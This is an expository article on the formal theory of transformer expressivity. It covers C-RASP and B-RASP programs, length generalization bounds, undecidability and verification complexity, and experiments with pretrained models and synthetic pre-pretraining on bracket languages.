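### Tasks with and without a program

On strings that contain only a's, the result of a plain C-RASP program stops changing once the string is long enough. Each symbol test has the same value at every position, so its count either grows by one at each position or stays at zero. A comparison between sums of such counts eventually stays true or stays false, and the same argument applies to the next level of nesting. So no plain program can recognise `(aa)*`, where the right answer alternates with each added a. Adding a periodic relation makes this possible, as sinusoidal encodings do for hard attention.

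Positional relations do not help with PARITY, because suitably spaced filler makes them useless, as it does for the languages E_k. If a program could test whether a string over {a, b} has an even number of a's, one could use the b's as filler between the a's to convert it into a plain program that tests whether a string of a's has even length. No such plain program exists, as shown above.

The flip-flop language `Σ*be*` has no counting program either. If it had one, a second program could detect two b's with only e's between them by looking for a b whose preceding position satisfies the first program. Huang, Yang and colleagues rule out the second program by combining a similar use of filler with a 2008 theorem by Krebs about majority logic.

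Every piecewise testable language has a plain C-RASP program. Such a language is a Boolean combination of conditions, each requiring certain symbols to occur in a certain order, with anything in between. A program can check each condition with nested counts, as in the formulas for alternating blocks. Plain C-RASP cannot test whether a string contains `bb`, which requires checking adjacent symbols, but adding a local relation makes this easy.

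Local relations also let a program work like an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This is enough to copy a string in which no symbol repeats, because each symbol has only one possible successor.

### A limit on how much information can cross the middle

Huang, Yang and colleagues used a bound on communication to show that copying arbitrary strings is impossible. Suppose Alice knows the first N symbols of an input and Bob knows the last N. Because of future masking, Alice can compute all the vectors in her half herself. Bob's positions can attend to any of hers, but for a periodic and local limit transformer, he needs only C log N bits from Alice to compute every vector in his half, where C depends on the transformer and not on N.

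The reason is that attention scores have fixed precision. Alice can round her vectors before anyone computes the scores, which sorts her positions into a limited number of groups. Positions close enough to the middle that φ may be nonzero go into separate groups according to their distance from the middle. Any query from Bob's half gives the same score to every position in a group. Alice therefore only has to send each group's size and the sum of its value vectors, each of which takes on the order of log N bits. Bob multiplies these by the right weights, adds the terms from his own half and divides to get the head's output. They repeat this for each layer.

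Suppose a model has to copy a string of 1,000 binary symbols after reading it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, such strings. If C is 10, Alice's message has about 10 × log₂ 1000 ≈ 100 bits and so only about 10³⁰ possible values. Many strings must therefore produce the same message. The model generates the same output for all of them, and this output can be correct for only one. With a larger C, the model still fails, but at a larger N, because the number of strings grows exponentially with N and the number of messages grows like N^C.

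Addition is at least as hard as copying, since adding 0 to a number copies it. The same bound applies to Dyck-2, because a model has to close a long sequence of opening brackets of two types in reverse order. To fit such tasks as inputs get longer, the learner has to keep increasing some quantity that the regularizer penalises, such as the number of layers or the precision.

The bound cannot rule out PARITY or the flip-flop language, because Alice only has to send one bit for PARITY and her latest a or b for flip-flop. Both languages are provably inexpressible in C-RASP, but Huang, Yang and colleagues leave open whether limit transformers can express more than C-RASP can. The theorem therefore does not imply that transformers will fail on these two languages, though experiments show that they do.

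### Testing the prediction

Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages from a 2020 benchmark. They found programs for 13 of the regular languages and proved that the other 4 have none. They trained on inputs of length up to 50 and tested on inputs of length up to 150.

| C-RASP program | Algorithmic tasks | Regular languages | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
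| Without positional relations | Majority with 2 symbols, majority with 26 symbols, sorting | 9, including `(10)*` and Dyck-1 of depth 12 | Generalizes with NoPE and APE |
| Only with positional relations | Three interleaved majorities, copying without repeats | 4, including `(aa)*` and strings without `000` | Generalizes with APE |
| None | Copying with repeats, addition, PARITY | 4, including flip-flop | Does not generalize |

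(For the interleaved majorities, they found no program without positional relations but did not prove that none exists.)

The results matched the predictions. To see how much better C-RASP does than a circuit class, one can treat each class as a rule that predicts generalization for its members and failure for everything else. The table counts correct predictions for APE:

| Rule | Algorithmic tasks (of 8) | Regular languages (of 17) |
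|---|---|---|
| C-RASP with positional relations | 8 | 17 |
| AC⁰ | 3 | 15 |
| TC⁰ | 5 | 13 |

All 25 tasks are in TC⁰, so membership in TC⁰ predicts success on every task. Membership in AC⁰ is the worst predictor on the algorithmic tasks. AC⁰ contains copying and addition, because its circuits can move any amount of information, but it does not contain majority, which a single uniform attention head can compute. On the regular languages, whether a language is star-free gives 13 correct predictions, no better than membership in TC⁰. Transformers fail on flip-flop, which is star-free, and generalize on `(aa)*`, which is not.

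Most of the tasks behind these scores came from earlier studies, so their difficulty was largely known before the theory existed. The researchers also chose each model's size and learning rate by its accuracy at lengths 51 to 100, and for most tasks they averaged only runs with perfect accuracy at the training lengths. The experiments therefore show that a well-chosen model can generalize, but they give little idea of how often an arbitrary one will.

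Results also depend on how models are tested. On the regular languages, the models only had to predict which symbols could come next in valid strings. In Li and Cotterell's 2025 experiments, models had to accept or reject much longer strings, and no run was fully accurate on Dyck-1 of depth 2, even though it has a plain C-RASP program. But in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), membership in C-RASP again predicted length generalization on regular languages. Models trained on lengths up to 200 kept high accuracy up to length 500 on languages in C-RASP, while accuracy on the others fell steadily with length. All these models were trained from scratch, so pretrained language models may behave differently.

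### Learning from a limited sample

Nobody trains transformers the way the theorem assumes. Real training uses a sample of the inputs, follows gradients and does not minimise this regularizer. Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that standard training has a similar bias, because random position vectors in a wide model start out with small products, which keeps the last term of the regularizer bounded. They agree that the theorem does not yet cover sampling or gradient descent.

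Two papers from 2026 study Guess & Check, a learner that draws all of a transformer's parameters at random and repeats until the transformer fits the training data perfectly. It is more likely to find functions that many parameter settings compute, and some researchers argue that this bias accounts for much of the success of gradient descent.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues apply it to C-RASP. They take a small "teacher" transformer that implements a program and ask how likely a random, larger "student" is to compute the same function. The student only needs to contain a copy of the teacher and have zeros wherever its other coordinates could interfere. If this fixes M parameters and each parameter has Q possible values, the probability is at least Q^(−M). A student that is wrong on a proportion ε of strings fits N random examples with probability at most about e^(−εN). With enough examples,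 wrong students therefore become much rarer than correct ones. The theorem requires

```
N ≥ ( M ln Q + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε
```

examples for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed program, M grows in proportion to the student's width times its number of layers, while the total number of parameters grows with the square of the width.

Take a two-layer student of width 512 with 8-bit parameters, and a Dyck-1 program with nine variables and counts nested two deep. Ignoring a constant in the teacher's width, the formula gives about 53 million strings for an error below 1 percent with 95 percent probability. Counting all the student's parameters instead would give about 1.7 billion. Even the smaller number is probably far too high, since most of the models of Huang, Yang and colleagues saw fewer than 2 million strings. (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' own Dyck-1 example asks for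 at least seven layers, because it counts each of the program's seven operations as a level of depth.)

This result assumes that the test strings come from the same distribution as the training strings, so it does not cover length generalization. It also assumes that student and teacher have one head per layer and that all parameters come from a finite set. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran no experiments.

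*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) extends the approach to longer test strings, but for weaker transformers. These round every step, including the sums inside attention, so they match LTL with "previously" and cannot compute MAJORITY. Because of this restriction, an automaton that never returns to a state it has left can track whether teacher and student have disagreed so far. If the automaton's longest chain of states has C steps, a student that agrees with the teacher on all strings of at most C symbols agrees with it on all strings.

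Random training strings work better when they are much longer than C. If the alphabet has s symbols, the automaton may have only a 1/s chance of moving forward at each symbol, so a string of length C may complete the chain with probability as low as s^(−C). The bound on the number of examples is then larger by a factor of s^C, which is about a million for s = 2 and C = 20. Doubling the length to 40 cuts the required number by a factor of at least 500,000, because at least half the strings then reach the end of the chain. If training strings are about s × C symbols long and the number of examples satisfies a bound like the one above, the error stays small at every greater length.

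Henry and colleagues tested this with ordinary gradient-based training on three families of tasks: detecting k alternating blocks, checking that all k symbols of an alphabet have occurred, and predicting possible next tokens as an induction head does. They kept only runs with perfect training accuracy and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. More complex targets needed longer training strings and more of them, while the size of the student made little difference. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed, as predicted.

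Their bounds show how the requirements grow, but they contain very large constants that depend on the number format, so they do not give realistic numbers for a particular model. They also do not extend to all of C-RASP, where the training length needed can grow faster than any computable function of the program's size.

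## Which questions about these programs can an algorithm settle?

An algorithm can decide whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. No algorithm can decide whether a given C-RASP program accepts any string, or whether two C-RASP programs accept the same strings. Both of these problems are decidable for B-RASP, but checking some small programs would take far too long to be practical.

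### From automata to chains of counters

The first question is whether any C-RASP program recognises the same language as a given finite automaton. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* answers it for C-RASP without positional relations, when the program gives its answer at an end token.

The method works on the language's syntactic monoid, the structure that also characterises what "previously" can define. Its elements are classes of interchangeable strings. The language `(ab)*` has six classes. One contains only the empty string. Four contain the alternating strings, sorted by first and last symbol, and are named `a`, `b`, `ab` and `ba` after their shortest members. The sixth contains every string with `aa` or `bb` in it, none of which can be extended to a string in the language. Joining two strings combines their classes, so `ab` followed by `a` gives the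 class of `a`.

The Krohn-Rhodes theorem, which the automaton-based proof for B-RASP also uses, decomposes any finite monoid into a wreath product, which is a chain of simple machines. Each machine is either a flip-flop or a finite group, in which every step is reversible, as in the two-state automaton for PARITY. C-RASP can simulate neither kind. Its basic unit is a counter with no upper limit, which has infinitely many states, so the classical theory of finite machines does not cover it.

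The new theory builds its chains from the integers instead. Each machine is a counter that adds an integer at every symbol. The integer may depend on the symbol and on tests of the earlier counters, but a test can only compare a counter with a constant. Without this restriction, two counters could recognise any language over {0, 1}, by the same trick that makes original RASP too powerful. With it, chains of counters recognise exactly the languages of C-RASP.

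### Dividing out one counter at a time

To find such a chain, the procedure picks a counter, treats its value as known, and computes which classes remain indistinguishable. It then searches for another counter that separates them. This is roughly like dividing a number by one factor after another.

For `(ab)*`, the first counter adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. Its value is 1 for the class `a`, −1 for `b`, and 0 for `ab`, `ba` and the empty string. Strings with `aa` or `bb` can have any value, so the first counter does not identify them. But in a string that belongs to `(ab)*`, the balance is always 0 or 1, so a second counter can add 1 at every position where the balance is anything else:

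```
              a  b  a  b          a  b  b  a
balance       1  0  1  0          1  0 −1  0
violations    0  0  0  0          0  0  1  1
```

Both strings end with a balance of 0, but the second has a violation at position 3. These two counters are enough to recognise `(ab)*`. The full decomposition also has a third counter, which records whether the string is non-empty, because the monoid distinguishes the empty string from `ab`.

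In general, there are infinitely many counters to choose from. The procedure narrows the search by putting two classes in the same group if appending symbols can lead from each to the other. The classes `a` and `ab` form one group because appending `b` leads from `a` to `ab` and appending `a` leads back. A string that leaves a group never returns to it, so the procedure can handle the groups in order.

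Within a group, the procedure considers only counters whose values stay bounded. Such a counter must return to its old value whenever the string returns to the same class, or repeating the loop would make its value unbounded. Each loop therefore gives a linear equation for the counter's increments, and the procedure finds all solutions using linear algebra. If a solution separates merged classes, the procedure adds that counter to the chain. Later counters can use its value, which may allow new solutions. If merged classes remain and no solution separates any of them, the language has no C-RASP program.

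This negative answer is reliable because a chain that used an unbounded counter would work equally well without it. Repeating a loop pushes such a counter so far from every constant that the results of the tests on it stop changing, as in the proof that C-RASP cannot express the flip-flop language.

The procedure takes polynomial time in the size of the monoid, but an automaton with n states can have a monoid with as many as n^n elements. The researchers therefore also give a version that runs directly on the automaton in time polynomial in its number of states. For TC⁰, by contrast, determining which regular languages belong is equivalent to the open problem of whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

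### Two similar languages

The language `(ab+bbaa)*` contains the strings built from the blocks `ab` and `bbaa`, and `(ab+aabb)*` contains those built from `ab` and `aabb`. Both are star-free and their automata look similar, but only the first has a C-RASP program.

In `(ab+aabb)*`, the balance of a's over b's is 1 after both `a` and `aab`. A program must distinguish these prefixes, because another a may follow the first but not the second. A b may follow either, completing a block and returning the automaton to its starting state. If the earlier counters cannot distinguish the prefixes, a new counter must change by the same amount on this b in both cases. It must also end at the same value, since the automaton reaches the same state, so it had the same value before the b. Therefore, no counter can distinguish the two prefixes.

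The automaton contains a flip-flop. From either the state reached after `a` or the state reached after `aab`, reading `ba` leads to the first state and reading `baab` leads to the second. The state therefore records which of these two strings was read last, which C-RASP cannot do.

In `(ab+bbaa)*`, the balance is −1 after `b` and after `bba`. Here only a b may follow the first and only an a may follow the second, so a second counter can treat them differently. It adds 1 for a b read at balance −1 and subtracts 1 for an a read at balance −1. With `num_a` and `num_b` as the counts of each letter so far, the program is:

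```
balance(i)  := num_a(i) − num_b(i)
down(i)     := Q_b(i) ∧ balance(i) = −2
up(i)       := Q_a(i) ∧ balance(i) = 0
num_down(i) := #[j ≤ i] down(j)
num_up(i)   := #[j ≤ i] up(j)
second(i)   := num_down(i) − num_up(i)
```

(The balance at position i includes the symbol there, so a b read at −1 gives −2.) In a valid string, the pair of balance and second counter is always (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (−2, 1) or (−1, 1). The program counts the positions with any other pair, and accepts if there are none and the final balance is 0:

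```
              a  b  b  b  a  a          a  b  b  a
balance       1  0 −1 −2 −1  0          1  0 −1  0
second        0  0  0  1  1  0          0  0  0 −1
allowed       1  1  1  1  1  1          1  1  1  0
```

The balance alone would not detect the error in `abba`, since it stays within the range that valid strings use.

A quicker test can rule a language out. A class is idempotent if repeating a string in it gives a string in the same class. If a regular language is in C-RASP, it is star-free and no group in its monoid contains two idempotent classes. The language `(ab+aabb)*` fails this test because the classes of `ba` and `baab` are both idempotent and belong to the same group. Some languages pass the test but have no C-RASP program, so only the full procedure can confirm that a language is in C-RASP.

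### Does the classification match trained models?

The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models without positional encodings on 125 regular languages. For each language, they split 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols between training and testing, then also tested the models on strings of up to 500 symbols. The models had to predict the automaton's state after each symbol. They made each prediction at a separator placed after the symbol, so they could not read the latest symbol from their own position.

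The experiments covered four groups of languages. Models generalized to much longer strings on languages definable with "previously" and on the other languages in C-RASP. On the remaining two groups, they failed on strings only a little longer than those in training. One of these two groups contains languages definable with "previously" plus a reversible machine such as the PARITY automaton, and the other contains everything else.

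"Previously" alone is therefore too narrow a predictor, and the wider class with reversible machines is too broad. The class of star-free languages is also too broad, since the models failed on `(ab+aabb)*`. The experiments do not clearly show whether C-RASP or the quick test is the better predictor, because few of the languages passed the test without being in C-RASP.

Li and Cotterell found that transformers generalized only on languages definable with "previously". The new paper suggests they may have missed the pattern because they tested only three regular languages in C-RASP but outside that smaller class.

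The failures are stronger evidence than the successes. For each language, the researchers picked the model size and learning rate that worked best on the longest strings, and tried up to 1,000 random initialisations to find five with perfect accuracy at the training lengths. Models still failed on languages outside C-RASP, even with ten times as much data. The successes show that training can find a good solution, but not that an ordinary training run will.

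Someone who wants a model to follow a fixed format or workflow can run the procedure before training. If the format can be described by an automaton but not by a C-RASP program, a model of this kind will probably fail on long inputs. This prediction does not apply to models with heads that attend to the preceding token, because the procedure does not cover positional relations. Even if a C-RASP program exists, a particular model may not have learned it.

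### Programs that solve equations

Checking a program that describes a model means comparing it with a specification. Two programs P and Q agree on all strings exactly when the program (P ∧ ¬Q) ∨ (¬P ∧ Q) accepts no string. An algorithm that could decide whether any given C-RASP program accepts at least one string could therefore also decide whether any two C-RASP programs agree on all strings.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string. The proof turns a polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. An algorithm for the programs would therefore also decide which of these equations have solutions, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do that.

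Any polynomial equation can be split into small equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z, where c is a constant. A string represents the value of a variable by the number of times its letter occurs. C-RASP can check the first two forms by comparing counts. It cannot multiply counts, so the string has to spell out multiplication as repeated addition. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string is as follows, with spaces added for readability:

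```
xx   zz y ZZ Y   zz y ZZ Y   zz y ZZ Y
```

It has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters are extra symbols that help the program check the string. Its conditions are:

- Every x comes before all the other letters.
- The number of y's minus the number of Y's is always 0 or 1, and is 0 at the end.
- A z occurs only when this difference is 0, and a Z only when it is 1.
- At each y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's.
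- At each Y, and at the end of the string, there are as many z's as Z's.

The program's counts always start at the beginning of the string, so it cannot measure the latest block of z's directly. It needs the Z's because each block of them cancels the preceding block of z's. At the next y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's is therefore the length of the latest block alone, which must equal the number of x's.

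For several equations, the string contains one section for each, separated by `$`. The program also checks that a variable has the same count in every section that uses it. For the system x + y = 5 and x · y = 6, the program would accept this string, where w stands for 5:

```
wwwww $ zzzzzz $ xxyyywwwww $ xxzzyZZYzzyZZYzzyZZY
```

If 5 is changed to 4, the program accepts nothing, because no two whole numbers have a sum of 4 and a product of 6.

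Whether a C-RASP program accepts any string becomes undecidable at depth 2, because any program can be flattened to a depth-2 program that accepts some string exactly when the original does. The flattened program reads strings with extra marks at each position that indicate whether each inner condition holds there. It counts the wrong marks and accepts only if there are none.

This result implies that no algorithm can always decide whether a particular C-RASP program recognizes the same language as a particular automaton, even when the automaton rejects every string. The procedure for regular languages decides only whether some C-RASP program exists for a given automaton.

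### Why no formula gives a sufficient training length

The size of a C-RASP program and the labels of all strings up to some length N are enough to identify the program's language. There are finitely many programs of that size, so we can choose N large enough that any two of them that recognize different languages give different labels to some string of at most N symbols. A learner with all these labels could test every program of that size and keep one that fits.

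But no algorithm can compute such an N from the size of the program. If one could, it would also solve the emptiness problem, by computing N, running the program on every string of up to N symbols, and concluding that the program accepts nothing if it accepted none of them. The required length must therefore grow faster than any computable function. This is why an idealised learner is guaranteed to generalize eventually, but with no computable bound on when.

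A short C-RASP program may accept only very long strings. For example, one can encode the equation x² = 61y² + 1 and require y to be at least 1. The smallest solution is then x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so an accepted string would need more than 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols to represent x². On all shorter strings, the program gives the same answers as one that always rejects.

Some shallow programs have computable bounds on the sufficient training length. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) proved that a sufficient training length can be computed if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two hypotheses are equivalent. They found a bound for C-RASP programs of depth 1 that is polynomial in the largest constant in the program, and a quadratic bound for MAJORITY.

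They also found a bound for a restricted class of depth-2 programs over {a, b}. Each inner condition tests whether the proportion of a's so far exceeds a fixed fraction, and the program then compares a weighted sum of the resulting counts with a multiple of the string's length. These programs cannot use constant terms, as in "the a's outnumber the b's by at most 4". *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows that they cannot recognise balanced brackets of any fixed depth, which an ordinary depth-2 program can. The bound therefore does not conflict with undecidability for depth 2 in general.

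In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derived bounds for limit transformers with one and two layers. Their bounds depend on the size of the parameters and on other properties of the transformer. Limit transformers can run every C-RASP program, so no bound that covers all two-layer limit transformers can be computed from their size alone.

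The undecidability paper suggests that its result may explain why trained transformers generalize only up to some length, even when they could express the right solution. This is speculative, because the theorem concerns the hardest programs of each size, such as those that encode equations with enormous solutions, and learners that must never make a mistake. Much shorter strings may distinguish Dyck-1 from the alternatives a model is likely to learn.

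Testing longer and longer strings will eventually expose any difference between a program and its specification. But if no difference has appeared, a verifier has no general method for deciding when to stop. It may still be possible to prove a particular program correct, and this is easy for the Dyck-1 program.

### Counting only up to a limit

Emptiness becomes decidable in the positive fragment of C-RASP, where programs can add counts but cannot subtract them or compare them with each other. Such a program never has to count beyond the constants in its comparisons. For example, the test 2 · #[Q_a] + #[Q_b] ≥ 3 is true exactly when there are at least two a's, at least one of each letter, or at least three b's. Nested uses of "previously" can express each of these conditions.

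Translating a positive program into a formula with "previously" can make it exponentially larger. If any string satisfies such a formula, then some string of length at most polynomial in the formula's size does. So if two positive programs differ, they differ on some string of length at most exponential in the size of the programs.

No smaller bound works in general. The program that accepts exactly one million a's needs only 20 bits for its constant, but it rejects every string of fewer than a million symbols. Softmax transformers that round every step match this fragment and have the same exponential bound. With p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer of this kind can recognise the strings with at least 2^p a's. At 16 bits, it would reject every string shorter than 65,536 symbols.

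So a verifier for these transformers could stop after testing every string up to that length, but there are too many to test in practice. A better approach would be to translate the model into a formula with "previously" and search for a string that satisfies it, which is an NP-complete problem. The translation may still produce an enormous formula.

### Why B-RASP programs are hard to check

B-RASP programs recognise only regular languages, so an algorithm can always decide whether a given program accepts at least one string. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, both for B-RASP and for unique-hard attention transformers. This means that it can be solved with memory exponential in the size of the input, and is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within that limit. Comparing two of these transformers is equally hard.

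The difficulty comes from how much a small program can require of a string. One of their examples accepts only strings that begin and continue like this, up to the number 1111:

```
0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b#...
```

Each block contains a four-digit binary number, one of the letters a, b and c, and a separator. At each separator, the program looks up the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by 1. It also checks that the letters in neighbouring blocks form an allowed pair, such as a followed by b. With four digits, an accepted string has 16 blocks and 96 symbols. With 20 digits, it has over a million blocks and about 23 million symbols, but the program is only modestly larger.

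Many such rows, one after another, form the kind of table that makes some B-RASP programs exponentially smaller than any equivalent LTL formula. The program can compare each cell with the cells to its left and above it, so it can check a tiling, in which each cell contains a square tile with four coloured edges and touching edges must match.

Each row of tiles can represent a computer's memory at one moment, and the matching rules can force the next row to represent the memory one step later. With n-digit column numbers, the computer has 2^n memory cells. The program accepts some string exactly when a valid tiling exists, so deciding whether it accepts any string means deciding whether a computation with exponential memory succeeds.

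If the computer is the binary counter from the comparison with LTL, the shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸.

If a finite automaton accepts any string at all, it accepts one shorter than its number of states. An automaton for this language would therefore need more than 10³⁰⁸ states. A recurrent network with D coordinates, each stored as a k-bit number, has at most 2^(kD) states, so it would need more than 1,024 bits of memory to recognize the language. At n = 20, it would need more than a million bits, while the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n. These questions are easy to answer for an automaton, but the automaton equivalent to a compact transformer may be too large to build in practice, so the transformer's compactness can make it hard to check.

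The construction uses rightmost tie-breaking to find the latest cell in a column. For transformers with future masking and only leftmost tie-breaking, the problem is in NEXP, which is contained in EXPSPACE and may be smaller. These transformers translate into formulas that use only "previously".

The table compares how long the test strings must be to settle every comparison between two programs of a given size.

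| Programs or transformers | Does it accept anything? | Sufficient test length |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP, depth 1 | Decidable | Polynomial in the largest constant |
| Positive C-RASP | Decidable | Exponential in program size |
| Hard attention, future masking, leftmost ties only | Decidable, in NEXP | Exponential in transformer size |
| B-RASP and unique-hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete | Doubly exponential in program size |
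| C-RASP, depth 2 or more | Undecidable | No computable bound |

Softmax attention without rounding is no easier to verify than C-RASP. Sälzer and colleagues proved that emptiness is undecidable for softmax transformers that can compare products of counts. Comparing products makes it possible to encode polynomial equations more directly.

All these results assume that input strings can be any length. A real model has a limited context window, so in principle a verifier could check every input that fits. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with the size of the window, so the verifier would have to reason about large sets of inputs together. Researchers have built tools that do this for feed-forward networks and compare these tools in a yearly competition, but Bergsträßer and colleagues report that transformers still largely cannot be verified this way. They propose adapting symbolic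 methods from hardware and software verification, and looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters and may therefore be easier to check.

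## Do the predictions hold for large language models and chain of thought?

C-RASP correctly predicted which tasks a pretrained model could extend to longer inputs after fine-tuning, though researchers have tested this on only one model. It is a poor predictor of how well large models answer short prompts. When a model uses chain of thought, writing intermediate tokens before its answer, the theory implies that many procedures a transformer can express will still fail on longer inputs unless those tokens have a suitable format. The prompting studies below used open models released in 2024 and early 2025, and apparently nobody has repeated them on the leading models of late 2026.

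### Retrieval and copying in pretrained models

*Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tests on ten tasks whether large-scale pretraining removes the limits found in small models. In the six retrieval tasks, the model sees a string and a query symbol, and must return the symbol to the left or right of that query symbol in the string. In the four copying tasks, it must repeat a string forwards or backwards.

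| Task | Input | Left or backwards | Right or forwards | C-RASP program with positional relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the only occurrence | `4a1b2`, query b | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Find the first occurrence | `4a1b2a3`, query a | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Find the last occurrence | `4a1b2a3`, query a | 2 | 3 | No |
| Copy without repeats | `a1b2` | `2b1a` | `a1b2` | Yes |
| Copy with repeats | `a1a2` | `2a1a` | `a1a2` | No |

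A program can find the first occurrence because the first a is the only one at which the count of a's is 1. These lines count how often the symbol b comes right after the first a:

```
first_a(i) := Q_a(i) ∧ num_a(i) = 1
after_a(i) := #[j ≤ i, j = i − 1] first_a(j)
hit_ab(i)  := Q_b(i) ∧ after_a(i) = 1
pair_ab(i) := #[j ≤ i] hit_ab(j)
```

The program has such lines for every pair of symbols. If the query is a, the answer is the symbol whose count is 1. No program can find the last occurrence, because a program that did could also solve the flip-flop language.

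The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) with five solved examples and strings of 10 to 50 symbols. The results did not match the last column of the table. The models were almost perfect at forward copying with repeats, which has no C-RASP program, and poor at retrieval from the first occurrence, which has one. In every matched pair, they also did better on the rightward or forward version than on its mirror image, which C-RASP does not predict.

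The near-perfect copying is consistent with the theory, because the theory concerns inputs longer than those in training, and pretraining texts are usually much longer than 50 tokens. The poor retrieval shows that a model may not use a simple algorithm when prompted, even if its architecture could learn one.

A harder copying test used paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomised Lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. With the same prompts, the smaller models copied passages of similar length from recent research papers without error. On the Lorem ipsum, the models sometimes skipped or inserted text. These errors almost always began at an ambiguous token, one with different successors elsewhere in the paragraph. An induction head, which looks up what followed the current token earlier, cannot resolve such cases. Jobanputra and colleagues did not measure how often copying failed overall,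 and their analysis left out copies whose length was far from the original's.

The difference between directions also appeared in a more practical task. Given 10 to 25 lines of a software project's change history, Llama models listed them almost perfectly in the original order, but less accurately in reverse.

### What fine-tuning changes

Jobanputra and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on each task with inputs of up to 100 symbols, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 symbols. Its training loss reached zero on all ten tasks, but on the longer inputs it stayed perfectly accurate only on the six tasks with a C-RASP program and lost accuracy on the other four.

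Fine-tuning also largely removed the difference between left and right. Backward copying relies on "anti-induction" heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and retrieve the token before it. Pretraining seems to strengthen these heads less than induction heads, probably because predicting what comes next is more often useful in ordinary text. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened them.

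This is the best evidence that the boundary found in small models also holds after pretraining, but it comes from one model with an old design. GPT-2 uses learned absolute positional encodings, as the theorem on length generalization assumes, whereas most newer models use rotary ones. Small transformers trained from scratch with rotary encodings also matched the predictions for retrieval. They did not generalize perfectly when trained directly to copy strings without repeated symbols, but a model trained on retrieval could copy such strings one symbol at a time.

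The researchers leave open whether these limits matter for a model trained on very long inputs. Such a model may rarely receive a longer one.

### Training on brackets before text

Researchers have also used C-RASP to choose training data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) briefly trained language models on strings from a formal language before training them on ordinary text. They expected formal languages to work best if they had hierarchical structure, as natural language does, and a C-RASP program, so that a transformer could learn them reliably.

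The comparison covers four languages. The first two are Dyck-1 and k-Dyck, which extends Dyck-1 to k types of bracket. The third, k-Shuffle Dyck, also lets pairs of different types cross, as in `([)]`. C-RASP can recognise it by running the Dyck-1 check separately for each type. The fourth contains strings made of one sequence written twice.

For each language, a 160-million-parameter model was trained first on that language, for the number of steps that worked best, and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. The last column shows how many steps on web text each step on the language replaced.

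| Early training | C-RASP program | Final loss on web text | Steps replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | Yes | 3.741 | 7.15 |
| k-Dyck | No | 3.743 | 3.57 |
| Dyck-1 | Yes | 3.760 | 3.01 |
| Repeated sequence | No | 3.792 | −0.25 |
| Other web text | – | 3.754 | 6.65 |
| None | – | 3.780 | – |

At one billion parameters, a model trained first on k-Shuffle Dyck needed 33 percent fewer tokens in total than an ordinary model to reach the same loss (1.10 billion versus 1.63 billion).

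These results support early training on brackets more clearly than they support the role of C-RASP. The losses for k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck differ by 0.002, less than the reported variation of about 0.015 for each. The k-Dyck strings also may not have required anything beyond C-RASP. The published generator for k-Shuffle Dyck never leaves more than 16 brackets open at once, and Hu and colleagues matched the depths of their bracket data. If the k-Dyck strings had the same limit, a C-RASP program exists for them too, since C-RASP can handle several bracket types up to any fixed depth.

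*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (Mita, Someya and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct counterexample. The researchers added marker tokens that make it easier to find each bracket's partner, producing a language with no C-RASP program. This language saved a billion-parameter model 31 percent of its training steps, compared with 29 percent for k-Shuffle Dyck, a difference well within the variation between runs. Dyck-1, which has a C-RASP program, gave no consistent saving. Having a C-RASP program is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a language to be useful in early training.

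The benefit holds up in larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. At 3 billion parameters, early training on k-Shuffle Dyck saved at least 21 billion tokens. Models with better grammar did not consistently do better on other benchmarks. Benchmark scores rose only when the early training had made a model better at retrieving information from far back in the text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also reports gains at 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters from small amounts of abstract algorithmic data.

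### Verifying plans with a growing alphabet

Sarrof and colleagues designed C\*-RASP, the dialect for alphabets that grow with the input, and applied it to plan verification. The input lists initial facts, a sequence of actions and a goal. The model must decide whether every action is possible when it occurs and whether the plan reaches the goal.

C\*-RASP divides the alphabet into a fixed part, for words such as `pick` and `at`, and an unbounded part, for the names of objects. A program can test directly for a symbol in the fixed part. It can only compare object names with one another, using a match test on tokens at fixed distances from two positions. For example, a robot may pick up ball B2 in room R1 with gripper G1 only if the ball is there:

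```
at B2 R1 ;          pick B2 R1 G1 ;
```

The test compares the tokens one and two places before the first semicolon with the tokens two and three places before the second semicolon. It works equally well for a ball that never appeared in training.

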